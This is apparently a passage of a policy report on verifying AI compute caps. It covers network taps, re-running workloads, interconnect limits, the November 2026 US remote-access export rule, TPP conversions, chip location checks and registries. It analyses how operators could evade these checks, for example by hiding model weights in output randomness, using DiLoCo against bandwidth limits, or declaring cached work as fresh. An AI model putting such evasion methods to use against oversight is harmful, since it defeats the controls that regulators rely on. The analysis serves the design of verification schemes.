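With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. The chance falls to 27% if only 0.01% are false. These odds apply to records of traffic, and a training run may use a lot of computing while sending very little data out of the building. A sample of edge traffic therefore can't put an upper limit on hidden chip-hours.

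The edge tap mainly makes it harder to remove or use the result of a hidden run. If the operator kept a secretly trained model on site and used it to answer customers, its answers wouldn't match those of the declared model. The tap would also slow the removal of the model, but perhaps not enough to prevent it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that small random variations in a model's output could conceal about 0.1 bits per token. On a site with 200,000 busy GPUs, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring exactly repeatable output would prevent most of this leakage.

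Taps inside the data centre would reveal more about training but cost more. Cankaya estimates their cost at 0.3% to 0.5% of the site's cost for the storage network and 0.2% to 1.5% for the optical links between AI chips. He would record only random samples of the traffic between chips, because there is too much to capture in full. Many chips within a rack communicate over copper, which glass splitters can't tap. Google's largest groups of AI chips contain more than 9,000 each, so a frontier training run could take place entirely within one group without crossing a tap placed between groups.

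Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tests whether ordinary hardware can keep up with a 400-gigabit link. The engineers used a 32-core server to hash live traffic:

| Packet size | Result on a 400-gigabit link |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | no method kept up |
| 512 bytes | no method kept up, but the gap was smaller |
| 1,500 bytes | every method except BLAKE3 kept up |
| 9,000 bytes | every method kept up |

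AI data centres often use large packets, so the results are encouraging. But each link would need its own server, which is practical for the few links at the edge of a site but not for the 10,000 or more inside a large cluster. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, would take up less room, but its hardware-assisted hashing peaked at about 162 gigabits a second because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice. Amodo Design concludes that some verification schemes will probably need custom hardware.

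The fastest methods in the test use a secret key, and anyone who has it may be able to make false data match a genuine fingerprint. But the operator needs the key to recalculate the hashes and check that the tap isn't leaking. The verifier could reveal each key after recording the traffic, or use a method without a key. Cankaya estimates that a mid-range programmable chip could run SHA-3, which needs no key, at 400 gigabits a second.

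### How re-running tests a declaration

Matching hashes prove that the operator kept the right data, but not that its chips did the declared work. To test that, the verifier has to repeat some of the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes the process for a request to a language model:

1. The operator declares which recorded traffic belongs to the request, which model answered it and which settings the model used.
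2. The verifier chooses some of the recorded hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the matching data and the model to an isolated computer room on its own site.
4. Two sets of computers, one trusted by each side, check the data against the hashes.
5. Both sets run the declared model on the same input and compare the answer with the recorded one.
6. If their verdicts agree, the verifier learns the result but sees neither the request nor the model.

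A different model would usually give a different answer, so a match supports the operator's declared model and input. The verifier can use these to calculate how many operations the request required. This is how the verifier checks declared workloads in compute accounting.

The computer that repeats the work doesn't have to be trustworthy. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya proposes a small, separate device that gives this computer only the inputs and then compares its output with the operator's. The computer can't copy the operator's output because it never receives it.

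An honest operator's output may also fail to match when the calculation is repeated. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and eventually a word of the output. The operator has to record the chip type, the software version and the other requests processed in the same batch. Many systems already give identical results when these are kept the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* also cites software released by DeepSeek that makes a large production model repeatable with little apparent loss of speed.

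A dishonest operator might overstate how much compute its work used. For example, it could answer one request, store the result, and then declare thousands of identical requests. Each re-run would match, although the chips had spent almost no time on the later requests. The operator could use the time saved for hidden training. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an unsolved problem.

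Cankaya argues that a total number of operations, or the share of them used for training, is too coarse to verify a serious AI agreement. This is clearly true of the broader rules he has in mind, such as allowing only approved models and banning certain uses. But a compute cap requires less information, and a verifier with a reliable count of operations from every chip could probably do without a record of every request.

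### Limiting the connections between chips

A meter records how much computing a cluster did, while an interconnect limit restricts how much it can do on a single training run. Copies of a model that train together have to exchange gradients (proposed changes to the model's parameters) at every step, but copies that only answer users don't need to communicate with each other. Slowing the connections between groups of chips can therefore block large training runs and leave most inference unaffected.

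Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the difference between training and serving users with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. One set of its gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes. If a training step lasts ten seconds, each group of chips has to send and receive about 260 gigabytes a second in total. A group of 72 GPUs serving users needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second. At that speed, sending one set of gradients would take 11 days.

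In July 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the results of a test of the idea on two servers with two A100s each, joined by a 100-gigabit link.

| Work on the two servers | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB a second |
| Training that synchronises every 500 steps | spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB a second |
| Answering text requests | about 10 KB a second |
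| Generating images | bursts of about 700 KB a second |

In all of these cases, a limit of 1 megabyte a second separated training from inference, except during the burst of traffic when the servers first loaded a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing for that burst or having the verifier check the model before it enters the cluster.

The training that synchronised every 500 steps was an attempt to evade the limit using DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for a while before combining its results with the others'. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the spikes still set off the alarm.

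DiLoCo might do better against a hard limit that slows traffic instead of raising an alarm. At 1 megabyte a second, sending 10 terabytes would take about 116 days, but DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours. Without a limit, the original run needed about an hour to move its data. DiLoCo would therefore take perhaps 20 to 30 times as long as unrestricted training, much less than the hundredfold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect from a reasonable limit. But the model had only eight billion parameters, and training a frontier model would involve exchanging much more data.

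The taxonomy casts doubt on network limits because developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. That evidence is weaker against a limit of 1 megabyte a second, which is slower than many home connections. Post-training may be a bigger problem, because reinforcement learning, which improves a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results, consists largely of inference and needs less traffic between servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, although MIRI's draft treaty limits post-training more strictly than other training.

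The size of each group of chips matters as much as the speed limit. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes groups just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model, with restricted memory, storage and outside connections. If a developer divided 10,000 H100s into groups of 72 that couldn't train together, each group could perform at most $1.8\times10^{23}$ operations in 30 days. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations would take one group more than four years at peak speed. A run of $10^{24}$ operations, where MIRI's proposed ban begins, would take about five months, so a strict cap would need smaller groups or more frequent inspections. Permitting larger models would require larger groups, which could also do more training.

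Under such a limit, it would no longer matter for a cap of $10^{25}$ whether the cluster ran at 35% or 45% utilisation. Splitting a large job into innocent-looking pieces wouldn't help the developer either, because the pieces couldn't exchange enough data. Scher and Thiergart cite such splitting as a reason not to rely on job size to recognise training. They also doubt that traffic within a server can distinguish training from inference, since both need fast connections there.

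An interconnect limit doesn't help with a hardware cap, because the chips still count towards it, or with a period cap, because the chips can still use it up by running inference all month. The limit also has to be in equipment that the operator can't bypass, such as sealed switches and inspected cables. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software took only a few weeks to build, but an operator could disable it, and it measured traffic only every 15 seconds.

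### What exists and what needs new chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists those most relevant to a compute cap.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | cloud billing records, power meters, on-site inspections | access to every site |
| Near-term | attestation with existing chip features, external network limits, chip registries | engineering and agreed procedures |
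| Needs research | protected operation counters, guarantee processors, proof of training | working prototypes and, for some, new chips |
| Speculative | network limits built into chips, training that several governments must approve | a practical design |

The mechanisms in the first row can't establish how many operations a suspicious developer performed. Protected counters could, but the taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If development began in December 2026, the chips would therefore become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a cap would have to cover many chips without such counters.

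The taxonomy has no separate entry for network taps. They would probably belong in the near-term group, at least when installed at the edge of a site, since Cankaya's design uses parts that stock exchanges already use to record trading. Nobody has yet tested the whole system in a working AI data centre.

### Objections and replies

Security is the hardest objection to answer, because the operator has the chips and can spend years attacking them. Attackers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, an earlier technology for protecting data from a computer's owner. According to the taxonomy, protection doesn't have to be perfect, because opening thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state, and inspectors could look for the damage. A hidden flaw added at the factory is a more serious threat, since it could affect every chip at once.

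Cankaya proposes avoiding any chip that both sides must trust. He notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build shared electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In his system each side uses its own computers, and both inspect the glass splitters and cables. Much of the verification then depends on guards, cameras and inspectors, who would have to make sure that no other connection leaves the building.

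A failed check also doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray can flip a single bit and make a hash fail. Cheating becomes easier if the parties dismiss every mismatch as a fault, and the agreement won't last if they treat every one as a violation. He proposes measuring the normal error rate before the system goes into use and agreeing in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

Operators also worry about losing trade secrets. Hashes and traffic volumes reveal very little, and the originals would stay on the operator's site even during a re-run. Signed operation counts reveal even less. Off-switches raise a different concern, because a foreign government might use one to shut down a country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several governments. A cap could also use meters that cannot stop a chip, but it would then need another means of enforcement.

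The cost estimates are low, but they leave out some of the largest expenses. Cankaya wants his whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. His figures for taps mainly cover equipment, and guarding every site would cost extra. An interconnect limit needs little or no new hardware, but a developer that accepts one can no longer use the affected chips for large training runs, including permitted ones.

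None of these designs can detect an undeclared data centre. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's proposal, objected that both sides would at least need to trust the tracking of chips, since a government and its companies could otherwise build a secret site. The author agreed that this was very important but left it outside the proposal, and thought the solutions would be more political than technical.

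## Chip counts, location tracking and the 2026 US export rule

The search for a secret data centre starts with tracing where chips went after they left the factory. Of the rules in force, US export controls come closest to a worldwide check on this, because they restrict who may receive the most powerful AI chips. Since 19 November 2026 they have also restricted who may use those chips remotely, with a threshold based on capacity.

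The 2026 rule responds to the renting of advanced chips. In October 2023 the US barred unlicensed exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it didn't say whether renting out computing time counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of those chips.

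### What the rule requires

The official text is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of them.

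The law firm Katten's guide *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of chips' computing power.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts providing that much compute to a restricted company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The Bureau will judge each application individually, so restricted companies may still be allowed compute above the threshold.

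Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from that requirement if certain reports are made.

### Converting TPP into chips

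TPP is, in essence, a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100's dense 16-bit peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so

$$\text{TPP}_{\text{H100}}=989\times16=15{,}824.$$

Under the regulations, aggregate TPP is the sum of all the chips' TPP (CustomsMobile copy, August 2026). Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives 758.3, so at most 758 H100s stay below the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750. For the older A100, with a TPP of 4,992, the limit is 2,403 chips.

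TPP has a clear advantage over a count of operations because it hardly depends on the number format. Halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the product of bit length and speed stays nearly the same. A regulator can therefore calculate a data centre's TPP without knowing what its customers run.

TPP leaves out memory, networking and software. Alibaba's XPU-A would have ranked above the H20 on TPP, although it was initially slower on generative AI.

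The US nearly used TPP to set a much larger cap. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries outside a group of close allies a default allocation of 790 million TPP each, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Countries that made security commitments to the US could have received up to twice as much. The government never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

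The table converts both US limits and three of the proposed limits described earlier into the same units. The last column is calculated assuming 16-bit numbers and constant operation at peak speed.

| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s | Most operations in 30 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, largest cluster outside a monitored facility | 253,000 | 16 | $4.1\times10^{22}$ |
| November 2026 rule, unlicensed compute for a restricted company | 12 million | 758 | $1.9\times10^{24}$ |
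| Miotti's speed limit | 160 million | 10,100 | $2.6\times10^{25}$ |
| AI Diffusion Rule, default for one country | 790 million | 49,900 | $1.3\times10^{26}$ |
| Aguirre's speed limit | 1.6 billion | 101,100 | $2.6\times10^{26}$ |

The November threshold still permits a lot of training. A restricted company that rented 758 H100s and ran them at 35% utilisation would perform $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's threshold, in about 14 months. It could reach $10^{24}$ operations, the level at which MIRI proposes a ban, in about six weeks.

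### Why utilisation doesn't affect the threshold

The threshold depends on how much computing power a customer can reach. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the trigger as "accessible computing power" above 12 million TPP. Suppose a data centre has two customers from restricted countries:

| | Customer A | Customer B |
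|---|---|---|
| H100s it can use | 1,000 | 700 |
| Aggregate TPP | 15.8 million | 11.1 million |
| Average utilisation | 30% | 60% |
| Equivalent in fully used H100s | 300 | 420 |
| Above the threshold | yes | no |

Customer B does 40% more computing, but only customer A's access is above the threshold. Even perfectly accurate utilisation figures for both customers would be irrelevant to whether either exceeds it.

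The threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. Renting 800 H100s for one day, enough for at most $6.8\times10^{22}$ operations, would cross it. Renting 700 for three years would not, although they could perform almost a thousand times as many. The rule is therefore a poor substitute for a training-run cap or a period cap, though a regulator could fairly easily add a duration to it.

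To check the threshold, an inspector needs to know which chips each customer could use. Contracts, quotas and the scheduler's allocation records contain much of this information. Job records aren't enough by themselves, because a customer may have the right to more chips than it has used. If a customer has 500 guaranteed H100s and can borrow another 400 at night, its access peaks at 14.2 million TPP, though its average may be well below 12 million. Since the trigger is access, an operator would be wise to count the peak.

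Fragmentation can leave idle chips unable to work on the same job, but it wouldn't obviously lower aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the individual chips' TPP.

Capacity is harder to calculate when many customers share a model. Jones Day explains that the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies. Suppose 2,000 H100s serve a model and one restricted company sends a tenth of the requests. The operator provides 3.2 million TPP if it attributes a tenth of the chips to that company, or 31.6 million if it counts every chip that might answer the company's requests. Usage data could still matter for a shared service, because the first method would need a record of each customer's use. A cluster-wide utilisation figure doesn't provide that breakdown.

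Checking compliance with the recommender exemption also requires information about how the chips are used. An online retailer based in China could presumably rent 2,000 H100s for recommendations without a licence, then use the same chips for other training. The number of chips wouldn't change, so an inspector would have to look at the workload.

### Linked data centres

The rule counts linked data centres together, because otherwise an operator could avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. According to Katten, linked data centres include digitally linked sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

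Three linked sites that each provide 300 H100s to the same customer together provide 14.2 million TPP and need a licence. If the sites are unlinked, each provides only 4.7 million TPP.

Links between sites are becoming more common. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that operators are connecting separate buildings, campuses and even regions because one site may not have enough power, cooling or space. Google, for example, intends to treat a whole campus as a single system. Counting chips by street address would increasingly understate how many can work together.

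The harder case is a customer that rents from several unrelated companies. It could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers, for a total of 110.8 million TPP, with each provider supplying only about 11.1 million. If the customer then connected the sites to train one model, the linked-site test might apply, but each provider would see only its own part, and a regulator would need all ten customer lists to notice.

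### Customer checks and monthly reports

A supplier is liable for what it knows, and Jones Day notes that under export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Suppliers must therefore ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to restricted companies, and must tell recipients that a later change in use may require a licence.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the Bureau expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before proceeding. Katten goes further and says the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use.

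The checks have to go beyond the direct customer. A company in Singapore might rent chips and use them to train a model for a company in Beijing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises suppliers and operators that they may need to know about their customers' customers and how those customers use the capacity. Existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators a right to that information.

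The law firms differ on who must file the reports for US-headquartered companies in the five countries. Katten says the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the reports to the exporter, reexporter or transferor. A supplier's report would be better evidence because it can provide a second record of what a data centre received, whereas a recipient's report is another declaration by the company that holds the chips.

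The US limit on direct chip sales to China is a simpler example of a limit based on supply. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips possible. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its US shipments. A regulator can check that limit from sales and shipping records without entering a data centre.

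The licences also require independent testing in the US to verify the product's performance and security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. This is useful for any cap based on capacity, because it gives the regulator a peak speed that doesn't come only from the manufacturer.

### Finding out where a chip is

Shipping records show where a chip was supposed to go, but it can move afterwards. In a case involving factory equipment, the Bureau found that Applied Materials, a US manufacturer, had sent machines worth about $126 million to its Korean subsidiary for assembly in 2021 and 2022 and then on to a restricted company in China without a licence. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay a penalty of twice that amount. The agreement came four to five years after the shipments, enough time for a developer to complete many training runs.

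Software on the chips could reveal a move sooner. Nvidia offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which it describes as a tool for managing large groups of GPUs. A small program on the customer's servers, called an agent, sends readings such as power draw, utilisation, temperature and errors to a central dashboard. Press reports have focused on its possible use against smuggling. The service reportedly covers more than 100,000 GPUs, though Alibaba's shared cluster alone is larger. Cloud providers outside the US will reportedly have to use the service from late 2026.

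The reported method of estimating location is to measure how long a GPU takes to answer a server whose location is known. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the answer takes $t$ milliseconds to arrive, the chip can be at most

$$d=\frac{200\times t}{2}=100t$$

kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

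The owner can delay an answer but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that only the chip can produce it. That requires attestation, since otherwise an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a GPU in China. A slow answer is much less informative, because it may mean that the chip has moved or that the traffic took an indirect route or was delayed by congestion.

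The method is also too coarse to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. A 1,000-kilometre limit around Singapore includes most of Malaysia's west coast and part of Indonesia. This would be enough to detect a move to China, but an inspector would need another source to identify which cluster a chip belonged to.

The rented chips that led to the November rule could be used from abroad without being moved. A location check on a GPU in Malaysia would correctly show it in Malaysia, whether its user was in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

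### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress, would require security mechanisms that can verify the location of exported AI chips. It was still a bill in March 2026, when the chip industry's main US trade group publicly opposed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The Semiconductor Industry Association says in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that it opposes smuggling but can't support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It also warns that hasty legislation could damage trust in American chips. Its members would bear the costs, so it has an interest in objecting, but its point about testing is fair. Location estimates based on network delay could produce many false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips, and foreign customers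 may not want their hardware reporting to a US company.

But software that times a signed reply is much simpler than a protected operation counter or a guarantee processor. The objection applies more strongly to a law that requires new circuits in every chip than to one that lets manufacturers use existing chip features.

### What a chip count could settle about Megaspeed

The dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud company that buys Nvidia chips, shows why location and access need separate checks. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed on a special list of restricted companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The public reports don't establish whether it did anything wrong, and a complete count of its chips would answer only part of that question because it wouldn't show who was using them.

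If inspectors visited every data centre the company uses and found every GPU on the supplier's list, that would be strong evidence against the claim that someone had smuggled the hardware into China. It wouldn't show who had rented the GPUs or who ultimately owned those customers.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the chips reach the declared site? | delivery records, serial numbers |
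| Are they still there? | inspection, location checks |
| Who could use them? | contracts, quotas, allocation records |
| Who controls those customers? | ownership records, financial investigation |
| What did the customers run? | workload records, repeated samples of the work |

A utilisation report wouldn't settle any of these questions. The customer behind a reported average of 80% could be a university in Singapore or a restricted company in China. If the reported average were zero, the GPUs could be switched off in the right building or running elsewhere under software that the seller couldn't see.

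If inspectors found 5% of the GPUs missing, the company might have smuggled them, returned them for repair or moved them to a site it forgot to declare. The manufacturer's repair records could help inspectors tell which. The count would identify the missing chips, and the company would then have to prove what had happened to them.

### Inspecting the chips

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors can test it by checking a random sample of chips, using the same formula as for false traffic records. If a site should have 10,000 H100s and 759 are missing, 38 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 759 are missing from 100,000, inspectors need about 400 checks for the same chance, which is still feasible in a visit.

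Inspectors have to choose the sample. If the operator chooses it or gets the list several days in advance, the operator can move chips between sites to fill the gaps. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting several sites at once or putting seals on the servers.

Sampling a list of registered chips is much less useful for finding unregistered ones. An operator could have 10,000 registered H100s in one hall and 2,000 unregistered ones in another, and every check would pass. To find the second group, inspectors need access to the whole building and some idea of what to look for, such as cables, cooling pipes or power lines that serve equipment missing from the plans.

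An inspection also covers only the day it takes place. Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting and the other methods for checking work inside a data centre depend on chips staying in place between visits. Cameras, seals and location checks could help ensure this, but they add equipment that someone has to protect.

### Power supply

Electricity provides a check that doesn't rely on serial numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts, or about one kilowatt each, including the rest of the site's power use. A building with a 10-megawatt supply therefore can't run many more than 10,000 H100s at full load, whatever its operator declares.

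Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These figures could be checked against each other. Suppose a company declared 20,000 H100s, which would use about 20 megawatts. If it used 35 megawatts, the other 15 might be powering other servers or up to 15,000 undeclared H100s. If it used only 8 megawatts, many of the declared chips would have to be idle, absent or waiting for installation.

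Power measurements are better at detecting large discrepancies than small ones. The 759 H100s that cross the November threshold draw about 0.76 megawatts, less than 1% of the supply to a 100-megawatt site. Ordinary changes in cooling could hide a difference that small. Idle chips are even harder to detect, because seven idle B300s draw about as much power as one that is computing.

A limit on power also becomes looser as chips improve. If a new chip performs twice as many operations per unit of energy, the same supply supports twice as much computing. Inspectors would need to know which chips are on the site and update the conversion from power to computing. They would also have to look for generators, solar panels and batteries, because a meter on the grid connection records only what comes from the grid.

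### Imaging from a distance

Satellites can photograph new buildings, cooling equipment, substations and power lines, so inspectors can use the images to find sites to visit, including undeclared ones. Thermal images may also show whether a site gives off heat. Large data centres take months or years to build, so repeated images can reveal one well before it is used to train a model.

The images can't show the number or type of chips under a roof. A building with a large cooling plant might contain AI chips, ordinary web servers or equipment for mining cryptocurrency. It might also hold far fewer chips than it eventually will, because companies often put up a building before all the chips arrive. The cooling equipment gives a rough upper limit on the heat the site can handle, which still has to be converted into a number of chips.

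Small clusters are much harder to find. At eight GPUs per server, 759 H100s need 95 servers, which could fit in part of an ordinary office or factory. Satellites couldn't reliably enforce a limit of 16 H100s, as in MIRI's draft treaty, because that many chips fit in two servers in a basement. Imaging would be more useful against a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips, the kind that could train a frontier model quickly.

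### Objections to limiting capacity

Capacity limits can block a lot of work that nobody is worried about. A hospital in Brazil or a weather service in Thailand now needs a US licence for advanced chips even if it has no connection with China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule's separate restrictions on chip manufacturing also affect chip designers in Israel, who can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have a higher status. A cap on installed chips would similarly restrict a developer that wanted more chips only to serve users.

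Regulators can reduce this burden with licences and exemptions. The November rule has both, and its 12-million-TPP threshold excludes smaller customers. But exempting a type of use weakens the main advantage of counting chips, because someone then has to check the use. A licence has a similar problem if its conditions depend on what the customer runs. Regulators could avoid this by exempting small quantities and particular users, but some exempt customers could then do things the rule was meant to prevent.

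Undeclared chips are a more serious objection. A registry of chips made from 2027 onwards would omit those already in use, and a US registry would omit chips that Chinese companies make for themselves. If manufacturers had made a million H100s and inspectors could locate 98.5% of them, the missing 15,000 could perform $1.3\times10^{25}$ operations in a month at 35% utilisation, more than the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. To rule out a month-long 16-bit run of $10^{25}$ operations even at full utilisation, inspectors would have to account for all but 3,900 chips, or 99.6% of the total.

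Some of the missing chips would be broken or in storage, and scattered chips couldn't easily train one model. The registry would still give inspectors a number to investigate, which usage reports from declared sites don't. Since only a few companies make advanced AI chips, a registry can also start from the manufacturers' production records, which the chips' eventual owners don't control.

Capacity measures don't show what chips are used for either. A hundred thousand GPUs could be used to train a dangerous model or to help people with their tax returns. If the chips could exceed a training-run cap at full speed, inspectors need evidence of what they are running.

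The November rule also faces a legal objection. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The Bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. Its reported position that the October 2023 rule already banned such services is hard to reconcile with that advice and its support for the bill.

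The Bureau of Industry and Security can reply that the rule applies to controlled chips and the purposes for which companies export or transfer them, both familiar subjects of export law. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the change as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, supports that view in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

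The argument is strongest for new shipments, where a supplier can refuse to send the chips. It is weaker for a foreign company that already has the chips and is only changing its customers. If a court rejected that part of the rule, the US could still count the chips it exported, but it would have much less control over who used them.
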